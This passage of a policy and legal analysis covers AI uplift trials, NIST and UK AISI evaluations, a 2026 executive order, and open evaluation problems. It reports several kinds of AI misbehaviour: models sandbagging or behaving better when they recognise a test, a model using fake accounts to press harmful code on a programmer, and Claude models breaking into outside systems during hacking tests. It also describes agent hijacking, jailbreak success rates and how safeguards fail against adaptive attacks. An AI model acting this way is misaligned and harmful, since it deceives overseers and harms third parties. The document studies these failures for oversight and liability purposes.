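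The results outside biology are also mixed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the UK's AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. RAND's researchers later described the uplift as statistically insignificant and said that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, counted completed steps instead of finished tasks. Its 38 beginners made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those with AI-written code completed 0.88 more steps on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps lets a small trial detect an effect it would miss by counting only finished tasks, but completing more steps does not necessarily mean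 completing an attack.

### How much do newer models change the results?

All of these results concern models that developers have since replaced, and some of the weaknesses that held participants back are gone. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat records and notebooks from Active Site's trial to find where people in the AI group had failed. On one core task, 56 people seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished. Lack of hands-on experience seemed to be the main obstacle.

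The notebooks, however, showed that many people had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan may have succeeded at the practical stage. The models had often given bad advice at the planning stage, which needs no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift.

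The change has been faster in hacking. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human participants. It concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes hacking skills much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. A developer therefore can't rely on RAND's insignificant result from 2025 to show that a model released in late 2026 adds little danger.

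Testing the agent alone is becoming a useful addition to a trial with people. If the agent does better by itself than people do with its help, the people are limiting the result, and an offender could leave the agent to work alone. Whether the agent does better alone depends on the model and the target. In the *Beyond Automation* study, an agent working alone with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed to get into any machine on the internal network.

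### NIST's draft guide to uplift trials

On 24 November 2026 NIST published the first public draft of a guide to measuring uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. A plaintiff who cited the draft now would be told that NIST has not adopted it, as would one who cited the unfinished guidelines on misuse.

A final guide could help courts a lot by making trials easier to compare. Paskov and colleagues' experts wanted shared libraries of tasks and agreed conventions for comparison groups. Without such conventions, a developer can choose a comparison group that makes the uplift look small, such as one with an older AI model, and report the result without making clear that another comparison would have produced a larger uplift.

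The experts also recommended keeping fixed copies of the models under test. A model may change during the trial, and of the nine difficulties Paskov and colleagues identified, this was the only one they considered specific to language models. In Active Site's trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result is therefore an average over several models, and someone who sues over one of them can't tell how much that one contributed.

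A guide could also address selective publication. Of the 16 studies the experts discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If developers registered every trial with a neutral body before it began, a court could at least find out that an unpublished trial existed.

### Are trials too slow and too expensive?

Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of the people behind it, writing for METR (2026). Four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run a trial like this for each one. The cost would also strain NIST, since $1.9 million is about 17% of what the agency counted for its whole AI centre in 2026.

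The METR author proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to check models released in between. If the danger became more pressing, researchers could recruit continuously and give new participants each model as it came out. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap, and AI companies could share the cost. The author sees finding people who can run such trials well as the main obstacle.

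The six-month schedule seems reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. It works much less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. The author makes a similar exception for releases that can't be reversed, and adds that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

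An out-of-date trial is less of a problem in a lawsuit than in a decision about a new release. A court hearing a case in 2029 about a 2026 break-in would need to know how much the 2026 model helped. Researchers could still run a trial of that model in 2029 if the developer had kept a working copy. Recreating the comparison group would be harder, because people will have had three more years of learning from AI and the internet will contain more AI-written text. A trial run in 2026 would therefore be better evidence of what people could do without the model, even though the model it tested was obsolete by the time the case began.

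### Do beginners tell us anything about experts?

Critics also object that beginners are the wrong people to test. A person who could cause a catastrophe probably has some training already, and AI might help that person much more or much less than it helps an undergraduate. Even a large uplift among beginners might not raise the overall danger in proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift.

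Some evidence suggests that how much people gain from AI depends on their experience. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams had weaker results. But this was not a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in other ways. Active Site's trial found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but nearly all its participants had very little biology experience.

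METR's author accepts the objection and wants researchers to start small trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure, and the work needs stricter oversight because the results could be dangerous.

A trial can use fewer experts by giving each of them several tasks and deciding at random which ones they do with AI. Each expert's work with AI is then compared with their own work without it, so differences in skill between experts matter less. But an expert may learn something from the AI on one task and use it on a later task done without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

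A trial with beginners might be good enough for the freight company's case, because the consultants were not professional hackers and the jury would need to know what the assistant did for people like them.

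## What has NIST's AI centre tested, and who sees the results?

By May 2026 NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that their developers had not yet released. Few of the results are public. The centre has published six assessments of Chinese models since September 2025 but does not appear to have published a comparable report on an American model in that time.

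### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to agree to testing, in August 2024. Their agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public. The centre has since renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

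NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes similar agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. These likewise cover joint research and testing before and after release. Developers often supply model versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

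NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, help developers improve their products voluntarily, and keep the government informed about AI capabilities and foreign competition. The centre can do all three without showing the results to anyone besides the developers and the government, and NIST did not commit to publishing them in its announcement. An outsider could request a test report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act lets agencies withhold a company's confidential commercial information.

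Federal buyers may do better. According to NIST, the centre agreed in a separate memorandum to help evaluate AI that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, is considering. A private firm like the consultants has no such help when choosing an agent.

### What the public reports contain

All six public assessments cover hacking. The table gives one hacking result from each of the first five. Scores are comparable only between rows that use the same test.

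| Model | Published | Test | Score | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | CVE-Bench | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

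The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Its security findings are the most useful for a lawsuit. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

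A business that put this DeepSeek model in charge of its customers' email after September 2025 would have trouble arguing that a hijacking was unforeseeable, because a plaintiff could show the jury NIST's web page.

NIST's December report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes this model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on a second set of hacking tasks.

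DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's AI centre put it about eight months behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. The centre had fixed its set of tests, which included a private one it had built, before seeing the results. On that private test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A jury that saw only DeepSeek's figures would have had a much more favourable impression of the model.

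To estimate the gap in months, the centre scores all the models on a single scale, using a method similar to NIST's mixed model but simpler. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

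The single scale can mislead, though, because the two models both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems and differed most on hacking and programming. Only the hacking result would matter much in the freight company's case. The centre therefore produced a separate scale for hacking in its next report, on GLM-5.2.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed a month later. The centre judged the model about as capable overall as an American model six months older, and about as good at hacking as one four months older. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model receives a flawed version and the repair, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 57%.

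The centre also studied GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks and stated no such purpose, even though each task could run to 300 messages. This weakness would matter in the freight company's case, because the consultants' request contained nothing malicious for a safeguard to detect.

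GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The centre did not check whether those answers were correct, so this result shows how readily the model answered but not how much danger it added.

The centre switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' abilities, then switched them back on to test the safeguards. An expert witness who presented an ability score as if it described the product on sale would therefore mislead the jury. The centre also ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and warns that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results. A plaintiff harmed by a customer of that service would have to show that the findings applied to it.

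In July 2026 the centre and the UK's AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their findings a week after the model's release and just before the date by which Moonshot planned to make it downloadable. They used ExploitBench and a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models had completed it in six or seven of ten.

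NIST concludes from this one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The Kimi K3 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% in the centre's report on GLM-5.2. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, but an opposing lawyer would ask about it. The centre could avoid such questions by explaining every change to a published score.

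Z.ai announced **GLM-5.3** in August 2026 but delayed releasing its weights, the files that let anyone run it, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). NIST's centre published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable downloadable model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They report that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

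### Why are the public reports about Chinese models?

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the centre to study Chinese models and publish the results. The results matter to American businesses, which build products on these models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, the centre can test one without its developer's consent and owes the developer no confidentiality.

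The choice also gives sceptics a reason to doubt the centre's impartiality. The centre has to assess foreign models and also help American companies, which would benefit from a bad report on a Chinese rival. When it published the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A defendant who used DeepSeek's models could read that statement to a jury and suggest that the centre had wanted a particular answer.

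The later reports answer the charge of bias fairly well. The centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An agency seeking only to promote American products would probably have left these results out. The centre also describes its methods in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat many of the tests, though not those that use private tasks.

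A more serious problem is that the centre publishes figures for American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. An American who suffers harm can sue an American developer much more easily than a company in Beijing, and would find it easier to collect damages. The freight company could learn from the GLM-5.2 report that GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking challenges, but not what the centre learned when it tested GPT-5.5's unreleased successors, if it did.

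### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

Since June 2026, agencies other than NIST have been responsible for the most important federal test of hacking ability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things.

The first is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of NSA decides which models are covered and must consult several other officials. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

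The second is a voluntary arrangement with developers, which would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

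The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, which may happen some time before the public can use it. The order states that it does not authorise a licence or compulsory approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part.

NIST has only a small role. The agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, but NIST does not set the threshold or decide which models exceed it. Its AI centre keeps its own agreements and can keep testing for chemical and biological dangers, which the order's benchmark does not cover. A developer could therefore receive separate assessments of its model's hacking ability from NIST's centre and NSA, and the public might never find out if they conflicted.

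The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problems. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about many models would attract hackers. The order provides no new money. The Service also suggests that Congress look at how the order fits with firmer action, such as the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That requirement may make it harder for developers to refuse a voluntary test.

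**The case for secrecy.** A good hacking test may contain working attacks on real software, and publishing it would give those attacks to criminals. The NSA might also want to use flaws it has discovered but not yet disclosed. Developers who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it while keeping most of its ability. A public score for an unreleased model could show foreign spies which company's files were worth stealing.

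These are strong reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide every result. The centre publishes scores from its programming test while keeping the tasks private, and NIST does the same in its AITE programme of sealed tests. The centre has even publicly named the downloadable model that is best at hacking. Once a developer has released a model and fixed the weaknesses that the test exposed, publishing the score with a description of the ability tested would rarely help an attacker much.

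Secret tests can also protect people who never hear about them. The order sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry are to find software flaws and distribute fixes. If a trusted partner used a powerful model to find the flaw in the freight company's server, and the company installed the fix, that would prevent the break-in and any lawsuit over it.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

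The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside body is responsible for catching mistakes. For example, a benchmark with too many easy tasks might put harmless models above the threshold, and the people who designed it would also judge whether it worked.

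The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers whose models they would assess for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud computing services after an outside assessment.

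This would probably make the classified results more reliable. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra step would take time and money, which could be a problem if the government has only 30 days with a model. The laboratories would also be more independent of developers than of the government, since they already work for some of the agencies whose judgments they would check. An assessor that wanted its next contract might hesitate to tell NSA that the agency's benchmark was poor. Allowing assessors to report serious disagreements to a congressional committee might help.

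The order has no public criteria for trusted partners. The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria based on what the partners do, after consulting the directors of NSA and CISA. NIST already knows how to do this work, and none of it needs to be secret.

Published criteria could also help in court. Suppose a developer gives early access to a security firm that keeps no record of who uses the model, and one of the firm's employees uses it to break into the freight company. If NIST's criteria required such records, the freight company could argue that the developer had carelessly given a dangerous tool to an unsuitable partner. Without criteria, the developer could reply that it had followed the government's choice of partner.

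### What a secret result costs an injured party

Suppose NIST's centre had tested the developer's agent before release, found that it readily broke into business servers, and told the developer, which released it anyway. The result might be the freight company's best evidence that the break-in was foreseeable, but the company does not know about the test. Its lawyers could request the developer's test records after suing, but they would have to decide whether to sue, and what settlement to accept, without them. A classified result would be even harder to obtain, because the developer could not lawfully hand it over. The lawyers also could not use Executive Order 14409 to get it from the government, because the order gives no one a right enforceable against the United States.

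A careful developer can lose too. If the centre had tested the developer's agent and found no serious problem, the developer would want to show the jury that result. But if developers are allowed to choose which federal results to reveal, juries will see mostly favourable ones.

Other firms also can't learn from results they don't see. Suppose the centre finds that a monitor costing $2 million a year would avert $3 million of expected harm a year, but tells only the developer whose agent it tested. If nine other developers sell similar agents and leave out the monitor because they don't know how well it works, the public loses a net $9 million a year that publishing the result could have saved. A court might not find those nine negligent, since they could truthfully say that no one had published evidence for the monitor.

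But publishing everything could leave the centre with less to test. A developer that expected every bad result to reach a plaintiff's lawyer might refuse to let the centre examine its unreleased models, and both would then learn less. That probably rules out publishing full reports immediately.

The centre could ask developers to let it publish only a short record for each model, giving the version tested, the date, the abilities examined, whether the safeguards were on, and a broad result. Waiting until 90 days after the model's release would give the developer time to fix any problems the test found, and the record would still come early enough for almost any lawsuit. NIST would need the developers' agreement but no new law, and it has already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic once.

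## Which evaluation questions are still technically open?

A developer that follows NIST's draft on benchmarks will have a score, a margin of error and full records. Both sides in a lawsuit could accept all of these and still disagree about what the score proves, because specialists have not settled some of the underlying questions.

Governments have written down part of the disagreement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members of NAAIMES, the international network that NIST's centre founded, had concluded by February 2026. They agreed on eight general principles, such as stating the aim before testing and estimating uncertainty. They also gave five examples of open questions:

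- Should a test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators with little money test first?
- How much should they publish?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole product and not just the model inside it?

Institutes in Singapore, Canada and France have since proposed answers to questions about products, publication and priorities. AISI expects the network to focus on AI agents next.

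These questions are mostly about how to plan and report a test. Six others bear more directly on whether a jury should believe the result.

### How much elicitation is enough to show that a model lacks an ability?

One success proves that a model can do something, but to prove that it can't, testers would have to try every instruction, tool and budget that an attacker might use. They have to stop before then, and there is no agreed rule for when they have tested enough.

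Sometimes the tasks are too easy to reveal a limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. METR still concluded, partly from trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

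In other tests, the model fails but might have succeeded with a better set-up. For example, NAAIMES refers testers to AISI's evidence that models complete more hacking tasks with a larger computing budget. Suppose the freight company's developer finds that its agent solves 45% of the server tasks on a budget of $10 per task, 53% on $100 and 61% on $1,000. All three scores are below a 70% limit. But if the score kept rising by eight points with each tenfold increase in budget, it would reach 70% at about $13,000 per task, which a thief who expected to make $1 million from one server would be willing to pay.

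NAAIMES leaves open whether using versions of a test that need less computing counts as good practice. The French institute recommends starting with light tests and testing more thoroughly only if they show some sign of the ability. This is a sensible way to find an ability, but a negative result is weak evidence that a model lacks it, because a badly set-up test would also find nothing.

NIST could measure how often testing at release underestimates what a model can do. It would keep copies of models, test them with the methods in use when they came out, and retest them a year later with the best methods known by then. The downloadable Chinese models that its centre has already assessed would be good candidates because nobody can withdraw them. If NIST did this for 59 models and no score rose by more than ten points, it could say with 95% confidence that release-time testing underestimates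 fewer than 5% of similar models by more than ten points. If a dozen scores rose by more than that, courts should treat a low score at release as weak evidence. Either finding might not apply to newer models, which may not resemble those tested.

### Can testers rely on results from a model that recognises the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. It may also perform worse than it could, which hides an ability. A model may also exploit a loophole in the grading, which makes it look more capable than it is.

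Testers can close many loopholes by restricting internet access and reading transcripts. Models' ability to recognise tests is a harder problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., 2026) notes that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. A model sometimes mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, and NAAIMES wants testers to report this. But NAAIMES also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this silent recognition as an open line of research.

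The resulting error could be large. Suppose testers see an agent break into a stranger's server in 2% of test runs. If it recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, its rate in the other half is 4%. If it recognises 95% of them, its rate in the rest is 40%.

Even well-informed evaluators can disagree about whether a model is behaving well because it recognises the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which the model posed as other people online and pressed a real programmer to accept harmful code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that no other model in the tests behaved as aggressively, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the test. In court, a clean test record would be good evidence for the developer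 if training explained it, but almost worthless if the model had recognised the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that recognition may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

More realistic tests help keep models from recognising that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had unreleased models continue real conversations that users had held with earlier models. The unreleased models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. This is encouraging for tests of ordinary behaviour, but it helps less with testing for dangerous abilities, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model a reason to use them, for example by breaking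 into a server.

To settle the question, researchers would need a method with a known error rate for detecting when models recognize a test and when they underperform on it. They could try the method on a mix of models without telling the evaluators which ones underperform on purpose. If the evaluators missed no more than one in 20 of the underperforming models, across several developers, a court could give a low score real weight. Some doubt would remain, because a model that researchers trained to underperform may be easier to catch than one that started doing so during ordinary training.

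### How should testers measure safeguards against attackers who adapt?

Safeguards have no fixed strength that a laboratory can measure once, because attackers notice what fails and try something else. A test that uses only known attacks will therefore make most safeguards look better than they are.

In an agent-hijacking experiment that NIST's centre published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack, which testers developed for that agent, succeeded in 81%. When the testers repeated their attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. These results are a reason for caution about the centre's later finding that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, because that finding did not show how the model would do against an attack designed for it.

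A better measure is how much work it takes to defeat the safeguard. Suppose 20 skilled testers spend 40 hours each trying to bypass the assistant's block on hacking requests, and all of them fail. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, the developer can say with 95% confidence that testers like these would need at least 267 hours on average to succeed. But if people around the world spend 1,000 hours on the problem in the first month, the chance that one of them succeeds could still be as high as 98%.

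Once someone publishes a way around a safeguard, everyone else can use it with almost no effort, so how quickly the developer repairs the safeguard also matters. If attackers need 60 days on average to find each new method and the developer fixes each one in two days, the safeguard is vulnerable about 3% of the time. If repairs take 30 days, it is vulnerable a third of the time. A jury could understand these figures more easily than a success rate on a list of attacks, and they would show whether the developer kept working on safety after release.

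NAAIMES left this kind of testing out of its July guide, except for asking testers to record any attempt to bypass safeguards. Researchers don't yet know whether the number of hours a safeguard withstands attack in the laboratory predicts how long it will last after release. Developers could help test this by registering their testers' results before each release and then recording how many days pass before someone outside finds a working bypass. If, over perhaps 30 releases, the safeguards that lasted longest in the laboratory also lasted longest in use, courts could rely on the laboratory figure. The testers would need to have similar skill for their hours to be comparable, and nobody has a standard measure of that skill.

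### Where should a danger threshold lie, and who bears the uncertainty?

Someone has to justify setting the limit for the server tasks at 70% rather than 50%, and decide what happens when the evidence is consistent with a result above or below it.

A recent disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company's models have crossed even its own threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, which a company is free to do with a limit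 it sets itself.

Evaluators remained uncertain even with more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

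A sensible decision is still possible under this kind of uncertainty, but it depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard would cost the public $20 million a year if the agent is dangerous and nothing if it isn't. A monitor that prevents the whole loss for $2 million a year is worth buying if there is more than a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous. If the only effective precaution is to delay the release, at a cost of $16 million a year in lost benefits, the chance has to be above 80%. The two precautions therefore need different thresholds, and a test result that puts the chance between 10% and 80% would justify the monitor but not the delay.

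The network's question about theories of harm matters because nobody can estimate the $20 million without some account of how a score leads to losses. Incident records would provide the best evidence, by showing whether agents that score 75% cause more break-ins than agents that score 60%. Researchers would have to adjust for differences in safeguards, because developers probably protect their most capable agents more heavily, which could make those agents look harmless.

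With better data, a legislature could learn what a 70% threshold would cost and how much harm it would prevent. It would still have to choose whether a developer must prove that its agent is safe or an injured person must prove that the agent is dangerous, which is a choice about who should pay for unavoidable mistakes.

### How can anyone estimate what a model tends to do?

To estimate how often the agent would break into a server when a customer asks only for a list of prices, an evaluator has to know what situations the agent encounters in use, how many of them give it a chance to misbehave, and how often it does.

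The opportunities are surprisingly hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

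Four cases in 481 million would be a misleadingly low rate, because a model with no route to an outside system can't break into one. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which the model had a connection and a task that made breaking in worthwhile. Lawyers would also dispute what the four cases mean. The freight company's lawyer would present them as proof that such agents attack real businesses, and the developer's lawyer would reply that the models had been told to hack a simulated target, which is nothing like looking up prices.

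Ruling out rare behaviour also takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks in on fewer than one task in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent runs with no break-ins. If customers give the agent a million tasks a year, that result would still be consistent with up to 100 break-ins a year.

**METR's review of Anthropic's evidence.** Developers have to combine tests like these with other evidence, and METR's October 2026 review shows how much that combination can establish. Anthropic's August risk report had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. Some of the report's eight main claims were about the models, such as that they were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in an unknown way. Others were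 about protection, such as that Anthropic's monitoring and controls would probably stop a known kind of misalignment from leading to a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

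Their reason for agreeing will not hold as models become more capable. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safety record is little reassurance about a more capable successor with the same tendencies. Their conclusion also wouldn't help the developer much against the freight company, because a model can pose a low risk of catastrophe and still cause many $4 million losses.

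Jurkovic and colleagues explain that the review was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. METR (2026) reached a similar view after reviewing other material, Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. In its review, published in May, METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion.

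Some researchers conclude that it is too early to ask auditors to certify such claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. This is a fair objection to certification, but a weaker one to using such evidence in a lawsuit, where a jury has to decide on whatever evidence there is.

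The most convincing evidence about agents' tendencies would be a record of successful predictions. Before release, a developer would use its tests to predict how often an agent would exceed its instructions, and someone else would then count how often it did. If the predictions proved roughly right for several agents, including for serious misbehaviour, that would show that the tests measured real tendencies.

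### Do results from before release still hold afterwards?

For their report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They explain that pre-release tests mostly run in controlled conditions, which leave out much of the variety of real use. They want developers and the businesses that use AI to keep measuring after release.

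NIST's report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, runs reliably, is clear to the people using it, resists attacks and misuse, complies with the rules, and benefits people on a large scale. The report documents problems but does not prescribe methods. Practitioners repeatedly told NIST that they needed guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents. They had not settled how often to monitor, who should do it, or how much of the automated monitoring people should check. In the freight company's case, both the developer and the consultants could use the uncertainty about human checks to excuse themselves.

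OpenAI's simulation study has some of the best evidence on how well pre-release results predict behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
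3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind and use its frequency as the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of them. The forecast frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

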